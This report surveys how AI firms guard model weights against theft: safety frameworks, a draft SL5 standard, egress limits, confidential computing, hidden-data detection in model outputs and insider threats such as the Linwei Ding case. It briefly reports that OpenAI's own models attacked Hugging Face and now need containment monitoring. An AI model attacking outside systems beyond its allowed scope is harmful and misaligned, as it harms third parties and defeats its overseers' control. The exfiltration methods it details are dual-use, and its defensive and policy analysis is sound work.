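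OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

The 2025 version also did not specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capabilities, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. This gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. That month, the company announced that it was preparing another version of the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

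**Other firms.** The table compares seven firms' frameworks. The last five entries describe the frameworks as of December 2025, when *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared them.

| Firm and framework | Risks it covers | Conditions for halting work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Firm promise to delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all close competitors have strong safeguards |
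| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical threats; hacking; AI self-improvement | Covers development and deployment, but OpenAI may adjust requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Covers development and deployment |
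| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | Covers both; development stops if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; hacking; advanced autonomy | Covers both |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; hacking; automated AI research | Covers deployment only |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI), Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Covers deployment only |

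The last column matters for theft because halting deployment does not protect a model already stored on the firm's servers. A firm with inadequate security has to stop or delay training to avoid creating weights it cannot protect. Amazon and xAI had set no conditions under which they would stop or delay training.

Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor released a model that could enable the same catastrophe, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable it, and Meta might conclude that its model needed less protection, even if the policy had not changed.

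Firms wrote the early frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The legal duty to comply makes precise commitments more valuable, but it also gives firms a reason to commit to less.

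### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND's description of SL5 lists goals and measures, but a firm would need far more detail to build an SL5 site. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of that detail in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier. Its technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier firms, government specialists and data centre operators. The document's contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

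The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many of the controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the overlay fills in some of them for SL5 and adds guidance. For example, one NIST control requires entrance chambers with two sets of interlocking doors, at locations the organisation chooses, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. The overlay sets those locations as every entry and exit of the area where staff can reach the protected systems. Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and can see at once what SL5 would add.

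The draft covers controls from ten of the catalogue's families, including access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. This first version is deliberately limited to measures that a firm has to plan years ahead. The full standard will build on the rules for Impact Level 6, an existing high-security baseline of the US Defense Department.

The Task Force isn't asking firms to operate at SL5 today. It wants them to have the option by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It chose these dates with automated AI research in mind, which OpenAI has said it expects by 2028. RAND generally recommends that a firm get the controls at one level working well before it invests in the next. The Task Force's answer is that some parts of SL5 cannot wait that long:

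- **Facilities.** The protected areas follow construction rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most secret information. They have shielding against electromagnetic leaks, no wireless devices and normally no windows. A firm cannot easily add all this to a data centre that is already full of running machines.
- **Hardware.** SL5 needs AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or physically attacks the chip. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a firm has to approach the manufacturer while it is still planning the chip.
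- **Staff.** Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter the protected areas without an escort. A firm needs time to create the vetting system, settle the legal questions and clear enough people to run the site.

The design places the weights in small, heavily restricted zones inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Each zone has to fit in one building and strictly limits how much data can leave it. Staff would have to carry anything larger on encrypted disks. The limit would make it very hard to train one model across several distant sites, because the sites would need to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that some kinds of training could synchronise once a day by disk.

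The isolated network supports training and internal use, but it does not solve the problem of serving customers. RAND concluded in 2024 that more research was needed before a firm could offer a model to the public at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues expect this limitation to matter less over time, because a firm may earn more by using a model that can automate research internally than by selling access to it. If they are right, a firm could keep its best model isolated without giving up most of the model's value. If it also sells access to that model, the copies that serve customers remain a weak point.

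### Can a firm keep out the strongest states?

The industry-funded Frontier Model Forum thinks AI's new capabilities do not require new kinds of security practice. Meserole, its director, told Congress in June 2026 that firms should build on established methods, such as access controls, continuous monitoring, several layers of defence and red teams, and adapt them as models improve. Firms already know how to apply these methods, can hire people experienced in them, and can introduce them without moving their research into secure facilities.

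Good evidence suggests that the basics deserve attention first. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a great deal but overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run security foundations are important. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in November 2026 that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considered the number representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

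But good foundations may not be enough against the most capable states. In 2024, RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Thiergart and colleagues conclude that a firm needs purpose-built sites and chips. Their standard still builds on established practice in the government's catalogue, and Meserole did not claim that ordinary methods would stop an OC5 operation. The disagreement is mostly about whether firms should start paying now for protection they may need in a few years.

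Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 once a model can automate AI research, whereas the Task Force designed SL5 for a firm approaching that point. SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading states, but a model that could rapidly improve other models seems likely to be the target of one of their few top-priority operations. Anthropic wants security to match the strongest plausible attackers, so SL4 looks too low if a leading state makes stealing the model a priority.

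Other experts doubt that a private firm can reach SL5. A company cannot investigate job applicants as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could be enough. A government might have to help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether encryption equipment can protect long-distance links between sites from a leading state, and they concede that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker. RAND also expected that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

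These doubts are stronger reasons to involve governments than to give up. If stealing a model required one of the few OC5 operations a leading state can run, the state would have to pass up another important target to attempt it, and many weaker states could not attempt it at all.

The most common practical objection to strict security is that it slows research. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short briefing on the field, describes security teams at AI firms as wanting stronger protection while trying not to slow development. Until recently there was little public evidence of such slowdowns, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have now accepted substantial delays.

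Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve weight security and its alignment work. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens already moved, and had set up highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

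The burden on OpenAI comes mainly from keeping its own models contained after they attacked Hugging Face. Its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

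Some of this work would also help against thieves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has cut entire groups of research computers off from the internet. RAND's experts had worried that isolation would be too disruptive, but OpenAI's experience suggests that a frontier firm can do at least part of its research this way. SL5 requires much more, including shielded buildings, new chips and far stricter limits on staff, so its full cost is still unknown.

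Amodei described six weeks as a substantial delay because only a few months often separate the leading US companies, and US models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. As a rough calculation, suppose a firm is nine months, or 39 weeks, ahead of a foreign rival, and a theft would erase the whole lead. A six-week delay to improve security is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 6 ÷ 39, or about 15 percentage points. The reduction would have to be larger if the thief gained only part of the lead, as seems likely when someone takes the weights but not the methods behind them. It could be smaller if the improvements also protected later models, or if the firm counted the harm that a stolen model could do to the public.

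## Keeping model weights from being copied out

To steal a model's weights, an attacker has to find a copy, get past whatever protects it, and move a very large file out of the firm's control. Firms put defences at each step because any single defence may fail.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company protected its model weights for the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic added more than 100 controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles. It designed the defences to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees from stealing the weights, but not a state that specifically targeted the company. Many of the controls were already common at other security-conscious companies. The main exception was a limit on outgoing data, which Anthropic described as more experimental.

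### Fewer copies and fewer people with access

The cheapest defence is to delete unneeded copies of the weights and keep the rest on a few monitored servers. Thiergart (2025) said in the conference talk *Security* that researchers at AI firms sometimes still had weights on their own laptops. Anyone who stole or hacked such a laptop would bypass all the data centre's defences.

Giving fewer people access also leaves an attacker fewer targets. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance per year of taking over any one employee's account. The chance of taking over at least one account that can reach the weights is then about 39% if 500 people have access (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) and about 2% if 20 do. The 0.1% is invented, but the gap would be large for any small figure. Anthropic restricts where staff can store weights, gives each role only the access it needs, and ends login sessions after a set time.

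Restricting access to model weights hinders research most. Someone who studies a model's internal workings needs more than its answers, and without access they have to wait for a colleague who has it. Thiergart thinks AI firms would lose too much productivity if they divided up information as strictly as secret government programmes do.

This defence fails when the firm loses track of a copy, such as an old backup or one left over from a finished experiment. It also depends on partners that host the firm's models. Anthropic requires these companies to have equivalent controls, including access logs and protections against their own insiders, but it cannot supervise their staff as closely as its own.

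### Interfaces that cannot export the file

If staff can reach a model only through a program with no command for copying the weights, an intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's account cannot copy them either. But engineers have to build and review a new command for every legitimate task the program does not cover, so unusual experiments take longer to start.

An attacker can get around the program by exploiting a flaw that lets them run their own code on the same machine. They can also try to slip a function that exports the weights into the program. Anthropic guards against the second approach by requiring extra reviews for some code changes, a cryptographic signature on each change, and a named team responsible for each critical part. Claude helps review routine changes, mainly to less sensitive files. This saves engineers' time, but a careful saboteur would try to make a harmful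 change look routine.

Employees' computers need similar limits because attackers often start there. Anthropic allows only approved software to run on these computers. It says this blocks less sophisticated malicious programs, but attackers could still misuse approved software.

### Two-party authorisation

Some engineers need direct access to the weights. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key and give a written reason, and a second person must approve the request at the time. The permission then expires automatically. An outsider who takes over one engineer's account must therefore also deceive or control a second person, and act before the permission expires. Security staff also have fewer legitimate uses of the weights to monitor under this system.

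Waiting for approval slows work, which matters most in an emergency such as a training run that crashes overnight. Firms may respond by letting more people approve requests or by making permissions last longer, and both changes weaken the control.

Two-party authorisation fails if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if two employees collude. It also offers little protection against theft through automated access. The software that serves customers has to load the weights without human approval whenever a machine starts, so an attacker who controls that software does not need to request approval.

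Anthropic's May 2025 standard did not cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had standing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. That group includes every employee who could use the two-party system. The control would still obstruct a dishonest engineer acting alone, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop one. Staff vetting has to deal with part of that risk.

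### Encryption in storage and on the network

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. If a firm encrypts its stored weights and its network traffic, a thief who takes a disk or taps a cable can't read the data. Modern processors encrypt data quickly, so the main difficulty is keeping the keys safe. The firm can't read its own encrypted files if it loses the keys, and anyone who steals them can read every copy they unlock.

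Encrypted weights become readable when the model runs, because ordinary AI chips cannot calculate with encrypted numbers. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that when a service starts, it copies its weights from a computer's main memory to the memory of its AI chips. The weights stay there, unchanged, for as long as the service runs. Software also tends to store them in large unbroken blocks and a predictable order, which makes a raw copy of the memory easy to interpret.

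Researchers have rebuilt a neural network exactly from data captured by a listening device on the connection between the main processor and the AI chip. In another demonstrated attack, a computer that was not involved in running the model copied the chip's memory without interrupting the service. These attacks matter especially to firms that rent hardware, since other companies' employees and customers may be able to access it.

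### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is using it by keeping the data in a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. The firm keeps the weights encrypted until the hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware and software are running. A key server releases the decryption key only if the attestation matches a list of approved versions. An administrator who changed the software to copy the weights would therefore not get the key.

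Cloud companies and chip makers already sell this technology. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for models that serve customers. The technology ranked fourth in importance among the security priorities in their survey.

Jain and colleagues cite studies in which confidential computing made responses about 10% to 20% slower, and they say most services run without it. It also makes it somewhat harder for engineers to diagnose problems, because the barrier against attackers also blocks their view. Gekker and colleagues add that firms struggle to manage keys across very large systems and to investigate incidents without looking inside the protected area. Chip makers have no common format for attestations, so a firm that uses several kinds of chip has to check each kind differently.

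The protection has gaps even when it works as designed:

- **Chip memory.** Nvidia's current system controls which software can read an AI chip's memory but does not encrypt the contents, because doing so would slow every calculation. Someone who could physically probe the memory might still read the weights.
- **Large systems.** The largest protected group of Nvidia chips fills one rack. Traffic between racks falls outside the protection, and a single machine without the feature breaks it for the whole group.
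- **Flawed software.** Attestation identifies the software that is running but cannot show that it is safe. An approved program with an undiscovered flaw will still receive the key.

Most work so far covers models that are serving users. Training is harder to protect because it involves code that keeps changing, saved copies of the model and far more machines. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of confidential computing across its entire model development process as a candidate project. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that it picked two other projects in April.

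### Buildings, suppliers and new hardware

Limits on network traffic will not stop someone with physical access to the machines, who may be able to attach a listening device or carry away a disk. Anthropic's 2025 measures included several layers of office security, controls on visitors, secure destruction of old storage devices, and a restricted list of hardware suppliers. These measures slow down repairs and purchases. They can also fail, because an approved supplier may unknowingly deliver a part that someone altered at a factory further up the supply chain.

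AI firms are taking on more responsibility for securing data centres as they build their own. In October 2026, Anthropic added data centre security to its goals because it was expanding its own sites. It also added platform security because it was running more of its work directly on physical machines, without a cloud company's software layer.

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, software that needs no new chips, to make weights harder to steal from rented hardware. It loads a model's layers in random order and scatters the pieces around the chip's memory. The program that runs the model keeps a map of the pieces, and without that map a raw copy of the memory is a jumble. CloakLM also fills the connection's spare capacity with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data across it.

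The researchers tested CloakLM with models of 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they could copy a chip's memory and reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours, but with it they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time. They also simulated using a listening device on the connection to steal a small neural network that sorts inputs into two groups. CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

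CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers when it rearranged the memory only occasionally. Loading took longer, by about 9 seconds for the smallest model and 36 seconds for the largest. The false traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, a useful but short delay. CloakLM offers no protection against an attacker who controls the operating system and can therefore find the map. Jain and colleagues tested it only against existing attacks, so a thief who studied CloakLM might do better.

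**Secure weight modules.** Gekker and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations that use them. It would resemble the hardware modules banks use to store cryptographic keys, but would also contain a powerful AI chip. Confidential computing relies on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. The module, by contrast, would have no operating system and would accept only a few fixed commands.

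One section of the device's memory would accept the weights once and never allow changes. A separate section would hold prompts and answers, and the weights could not be copied into it. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations, and the device would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. The designers aim to keep the slowdown below 10%.

Nobody has built such a module, and Gekker and colleagues think a complete one is probably several years away. Leading firms estimate that just developing casings that can resist a state's attacks would take 18 months to four years. The module would not prevent distillation, because customers would still receive the model's answers. It would suit finished models much better than models still in training, whose weights change constantly.

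### Limits on outgoing data

An attacker who has reached the weights still has to send them out of the network. An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. It works unusually well for AI models because their files are so large. The table gives illustrative figures for a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total.

| Outgoing speed | Full file (2 terabytes) | File shrunk 16-fold (125 gigabytes) |
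|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 14 days |

At the higher speed of 10 million bytes a second, copying 2 trillion bytes takes about 2.3 days. At the lower speed it takes more than seven months, so the firm has more time to notice the theft and may have released a better model by the time the copying ends. But if the thief can shrink the file, copying it at the lower speed takes only two weeks. Someone also has to respond when traffic looks unusual, or the thief can wait for the copying to finish.

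In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary. It hoped eventually to set them low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would be very unlikely to finish copying the weights before the company noticed. To introduce the limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving the network and why, which also helped them detect intruders.

Controls on copying weights can also hinder legitimate transfers, since a firm sometimes has to move a whole model to a new data centre or make a backup. Each exception to the controls gives an attacker another possible way to copy the weights out. After introducing its 2025 controls, Anthropic listed reducing such exceptions and bypasses as a continuing task.

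The limit must also apply to all servers combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different piece of the model from each. If the firm capped each server at 100 kilobytes a second but set no overall limit, the servers could together send a gigabyte a second and copy out the 2-terabyte file in 33 minutes.

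A firm cannot set the overall limit on outgoing data below what its customers need. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, the service sends out 3 terabytes a day, more than the size of the model. A user who also receives a picture and half an hour each of speech and video accounts for about 38,500 times as much data as one who receives only text. One remedy is to produce pictures and video on separate servers, so that the machines holding the language model's weights need to send only a little data.

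### How compression helps a thief

These usage figures come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which examines how much a thief could gain by shrinking a model before sending it. It assumes that the attacker already controls a server and can read the weights, but cannot enter the building. In this scenario, the firm inspects its outgoing traffic, so the attacker hides data in ordinary answers to customer accounts that the attacker controls.

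Their model of the theft has two steps. The first gives the number of days needed:

days = (file size ÷ compression) ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × share that can carry hidden data)

The second gives the chance that the attacker finishes before the firm notices. If the firm has a fixed chance p of detecting the attack each day, that chance is (1 − p) raised to the number of days the attack takes.

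Brown and colleagues applied this to a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed that the attacker has up to 200,000 accounts, that hidden data can take up a tenth of each answer, and that the firm has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day. Those figures give the following results:

| What each account receives daily | Compression | Days needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
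| Ten pages of text | None | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| Ten pages of text | 32-fold | 188 | 83% |
| Text and one picture | None | 118 | 89% |
| Text and one picture | 32-fold | 3.7 | 99.6% |

Compression makes the greatest difference to a text-only service, where a theft that had almost no chance of working becomes likely to succeed. The result depends heavily on the other assumptions. If the firm had a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the chance of success in the second row would fall from 83% to 15%. If the attacker had 2,000 accounts, the theft would take about 51 years. The formula also leaves out the possibility that sending more data makes detection more likely, a limitation that Brown and colleagues acknowledge.

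The compression worked better than earlier methods because a thief, unlike a company serving customers, doesn't need a small model that runs immediately. The thief can accept a badly damaged model and repair it with further training, which costs far less than training one from scratch.

The best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model. Brown and colleagues compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which is nearly 14-fold, although they describe it as 16-fold. They then repaired it with further training on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used. The repaired model scored 54.9% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 56.5% before compression. A model with random weights scored about 25% after the same further training, which is no better than guessing, so the knowledge had survived in the compressed file.

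Scores fell further in other tests. Compressing the small model about 28-fold cut its score to 48.4%. A larger version with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 10-fold compression, though it received much less repair training. Brown and colleagues suspect that large models are easier to compress, and estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They did not test what the model could still do.

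Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model, so the 16-fold column in the earlier table shows a plausible risk that has not been measured. Some firms also serve models they have already compressed. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up about four bits each, so reducing them to one bit would make the file only four times smaller.

Brown and colleagues then tried three defences:

- **Making weights harder to compress.** Extra training that made the weights less alike raised the size of the compressed file by only 3% to 10%. That would add about a day to a 14-day theft.
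- **Changing the weights regularly.** A firm can rearrange the numbers in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could cheaply undo this for one layer. Restoring a whole model at once seemed much harder.
- **Watermarking each copy.** The researchers hid a 128-bit code in one layer to record the time and server. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after further training.

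The researchers consider the watermark the most promising option because it is cheap and fairly durable. It cannot prevent theft, but a firm could use it to identify which server the stolen copy came from. The researchers did not test whether it survives deliberate attempts to remove it. The firm would also need to obtain the stolen model to check for the watermark, so the method would not help if an intelligence service kept its copy private.

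### Checking answers for hidden data

A firm can slow the theft of weights through a model's answers by checking whether anyone has tampered with how its servers choose words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers. An attacker who controls the server can manipulate some of these choices to hide weight data in an answer that still reads normally.

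Rinberg and colleagues designed a check that relies on reproducing the random numbers from a starting number called a seed, which the firm can record. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of past prompts with the same seeds and compares the tokens. Small rounding differences between chips cause some mismatches even when the original server has not been compromised, so the method also estimates how likely each mismatch would be in that case.

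On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited an attacker to hiding less than 0.5% of the data they could otherwise send, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. That would make a theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check adds only a modest amount of computation because the trusted server checks only a sample of answers, and processing a finished answer is typically three to ten times faster than writing one.

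The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot alter the logs, take over the trusted server, predict which answers it will check, or send data out by another route. An attacker who has broken into the rest of the network might well violate one of these assumptions, so the firm has to isolate the checking system carefully.

The 2025 study also left open how a firm should combine evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. Against an attacker who did not know the seed, the rule missed every attack and raised a false alarm on every honest series of answers.

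Their replacement keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when suspicious mismatches occur more often than they did on honest traffic, and falls otherwise. The firm investigates if the score reaches 200. This threshold keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%, however long the monitoring continues, as long as customers' prompts and the firm's software stay similar to those used to set it up. After a major software update, the firm would therefore need to measure honest traffic again.

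The new test detected an attacker who did not know the seed in all 1,000 simulated series for each of four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to detect, because they can limit their changes to tokens where two choices were almost tied and an honest mismatch would be unsurprising. The test detected such an attacker every time on one model, at 0.026 hidden bits per token, but never within 250 answers on another, at 0.030 bits per token.

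A leak that slow is a poor way to steal a whole model. The illustrative file, already shrunk to 125 gigabytes, contains a trillion bits. At 0.03 bits per token, the thief would need about 33 trillion tokens. With 200,000 accounts that each received ten pages a day, that would take around 68 years. If each account received a million tokens a day, as heavy users of AI agents might, it would take about 170 days, though the thief would have to obtain 200 billion tokens a day without attracting attention. A 256-bit cryptographic key, however, would fit in about 8,500 tokens, or roughly 13 pages of text. Checking outputs therefore protects large files far better than it protects passwords, keys or short research secrets.

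### Which defences firms already use

Since its May 2025 account, Anthropic has begun applying some of this work to its live service. By October 2026 it had built a prototype there that checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. The prototype is mainly meant to detect tampering, but the check is closely related to Rinberg and colleagues' method, and an Anthropic employee co-wrote both studies of hidden data. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all tokens passed between its internal systems. The signatures have so far revealed one rare, harmless fault.

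Anthropic has also tested networks with no outside connection, the strictest form of egress limit. In May 2026 it doubted they would be practical within one or two years and postponed the project's first stage to concentrate on broader security improvements. By October it had run work in prototype environments to measure the effect on productivity, and it planned to put some systems that answer prompts into isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not focus on matching physical security.

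| Defence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access limits, code reviews and encryption | In ordinary use |
| Two-party authorisation | In use at Anthropic since at least May 2025 |
| Egress limits | In use at Anthropic, which called its 2025 version preliminary |
| Confidential computing | On sale; AI and cloud firms are extending it to frontier models |
| Checking that answers come from the right weights | Prototype on Anthropic's live service |
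| Isolated networks | Prototypes at Anthropic, with some live use planned |
| CloakLM, watermarks and tests for hidden data | Research experiments on open-weight models |
| Secure weight modules | Proposal, probably several years from production |

Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of key security improvements by 1 July 2027. It leaves some details out of the public version of its plans to avoid helping attackers.

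## Guarding against insiders

An insider is someone with legitimate access to a firm's systems, buildings or conversations. Passwords, security keys and network barriers keep out people without permission, so they do little against an insider who already has it. Insiders also know where the valuable files are and which requests colleagues approve without much thought. Egress limits still make it harder to steal a terabyte of weights, but they barely protect a training method that fits on one page.

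Some insiders steal willingly, for money, a new job or revenge. Others are coerced, for example by a foreign government that threatens their relatives. Insiders can also be deceived into helping a thief without knowing it. A researcher at a conference, for example, might explain a technique to a stranger posing as an academic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers work in a culture that values openness, and that the complexity of AI systems gives a stranger many believable reasons to ask technical questions.

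A measure that works against one kind of insider may not work against another. The threat of prison may deter a willing thief, but someone whose parents are in danger may fear prison less than harm to them. Training can help a researcher recognise a suspicious approach, but it won't stop a colleague who has decided to sell secrets. Limiting each person's access helps in all these cases because it reduces how much anyone can give away.

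### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the indictment did not include model weights.

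Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent nearly five months in China that winter and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

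Google already had many of the usual controls. It logged file transfers and limited network access for employees travelling to China. Automated tools and human analysts also compared badge records with login locations. Ding copied the contents of documents into new files before uploading them, which helped him evade immediate detection.

Google did notice when Ding uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. Six days later, he told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He did not mention the earlier files. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing five weeks earlier. It suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, more than 19 months after the first. Security footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's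 badge on three days in December, at Ding's request, so that he would seem to be in the office. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

The easiest improvement would have been to search Ding's past activity when he signed the statement on 8 December. Google had the logs, and one unauthorised upload is a good reason to look for others. The search would have exposed the theft three weeks earlier. The delay mattered because Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after promising that he had deleted everything. Evidence at the trial showed that he did this less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*.

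To catch Linwei Ding in 2022, Google would have needed to block or review uploads from work computers to personal storage accounts, whatever the files seemed to contain. The logs recorded the transfers, so such a rule could probably have exposed him within weeks. But employees sometimes upload files for innocent reasons, and someone has to check each case.

Narrower access might also have limited what Ding could take. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that, according to his lawyers, more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. The lawyers had a reason to make Google look careless, since the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. The indictment says that Google restricted the secrets to staff whose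 work related to them. But Ding's job centred on software for chips bought from other companies, and it is not obvious that he needed detailed designs of Google's own chips.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge sentenced him on 1 September to a year in prison, less one day, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard sentencing range was only zero to six months. By October Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former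 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Someone who expects stolen designs to make their company valuable may not be much deterred by a year in prison, so firms have to rely mainly on prevention and early detection.

### Building an insider programme

An insider-threat programme starts with a list of roles and what each one can access. Job titles are a poor guide to access, because a junior administrator who maintains the document system may be able to open more files than a senior scientist. The list has to include contractors and temporary staff. The firm can then reserve its strictest controls for the roles in which a person could do the most damage, and leave most employees alone.

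The role should also determine how thoroughly a firm checks someone before hiring them. For most jobs, confirming identity, qualifications and past employment may be enough. For someone who will handle weights or unreleased research, the firm also has reason to ask about outside businesses and serious debts. These checks can expose an applicant with an invented career, but they would probably not have stopped Ding, who began stealing three years after he joined. A firm therefore needs to repeat them when someone moves into a more sensitive role. It also needs to ask regularly about outside work, because a contractual ban on competing jobs, like the one Google had, does little unless the firm checks whether employees are following it.

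Employees tend to accumulate permissions as they move between projects. To prevent this, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend "just-in-time" access, which gives an employee extra permissions for a specific task and removes them afterwards. Anthropic's two-party authorisation for weights works on the same principle. Temporary access also makes monitoring easier, because a request unrelated to someone's current work stands out.

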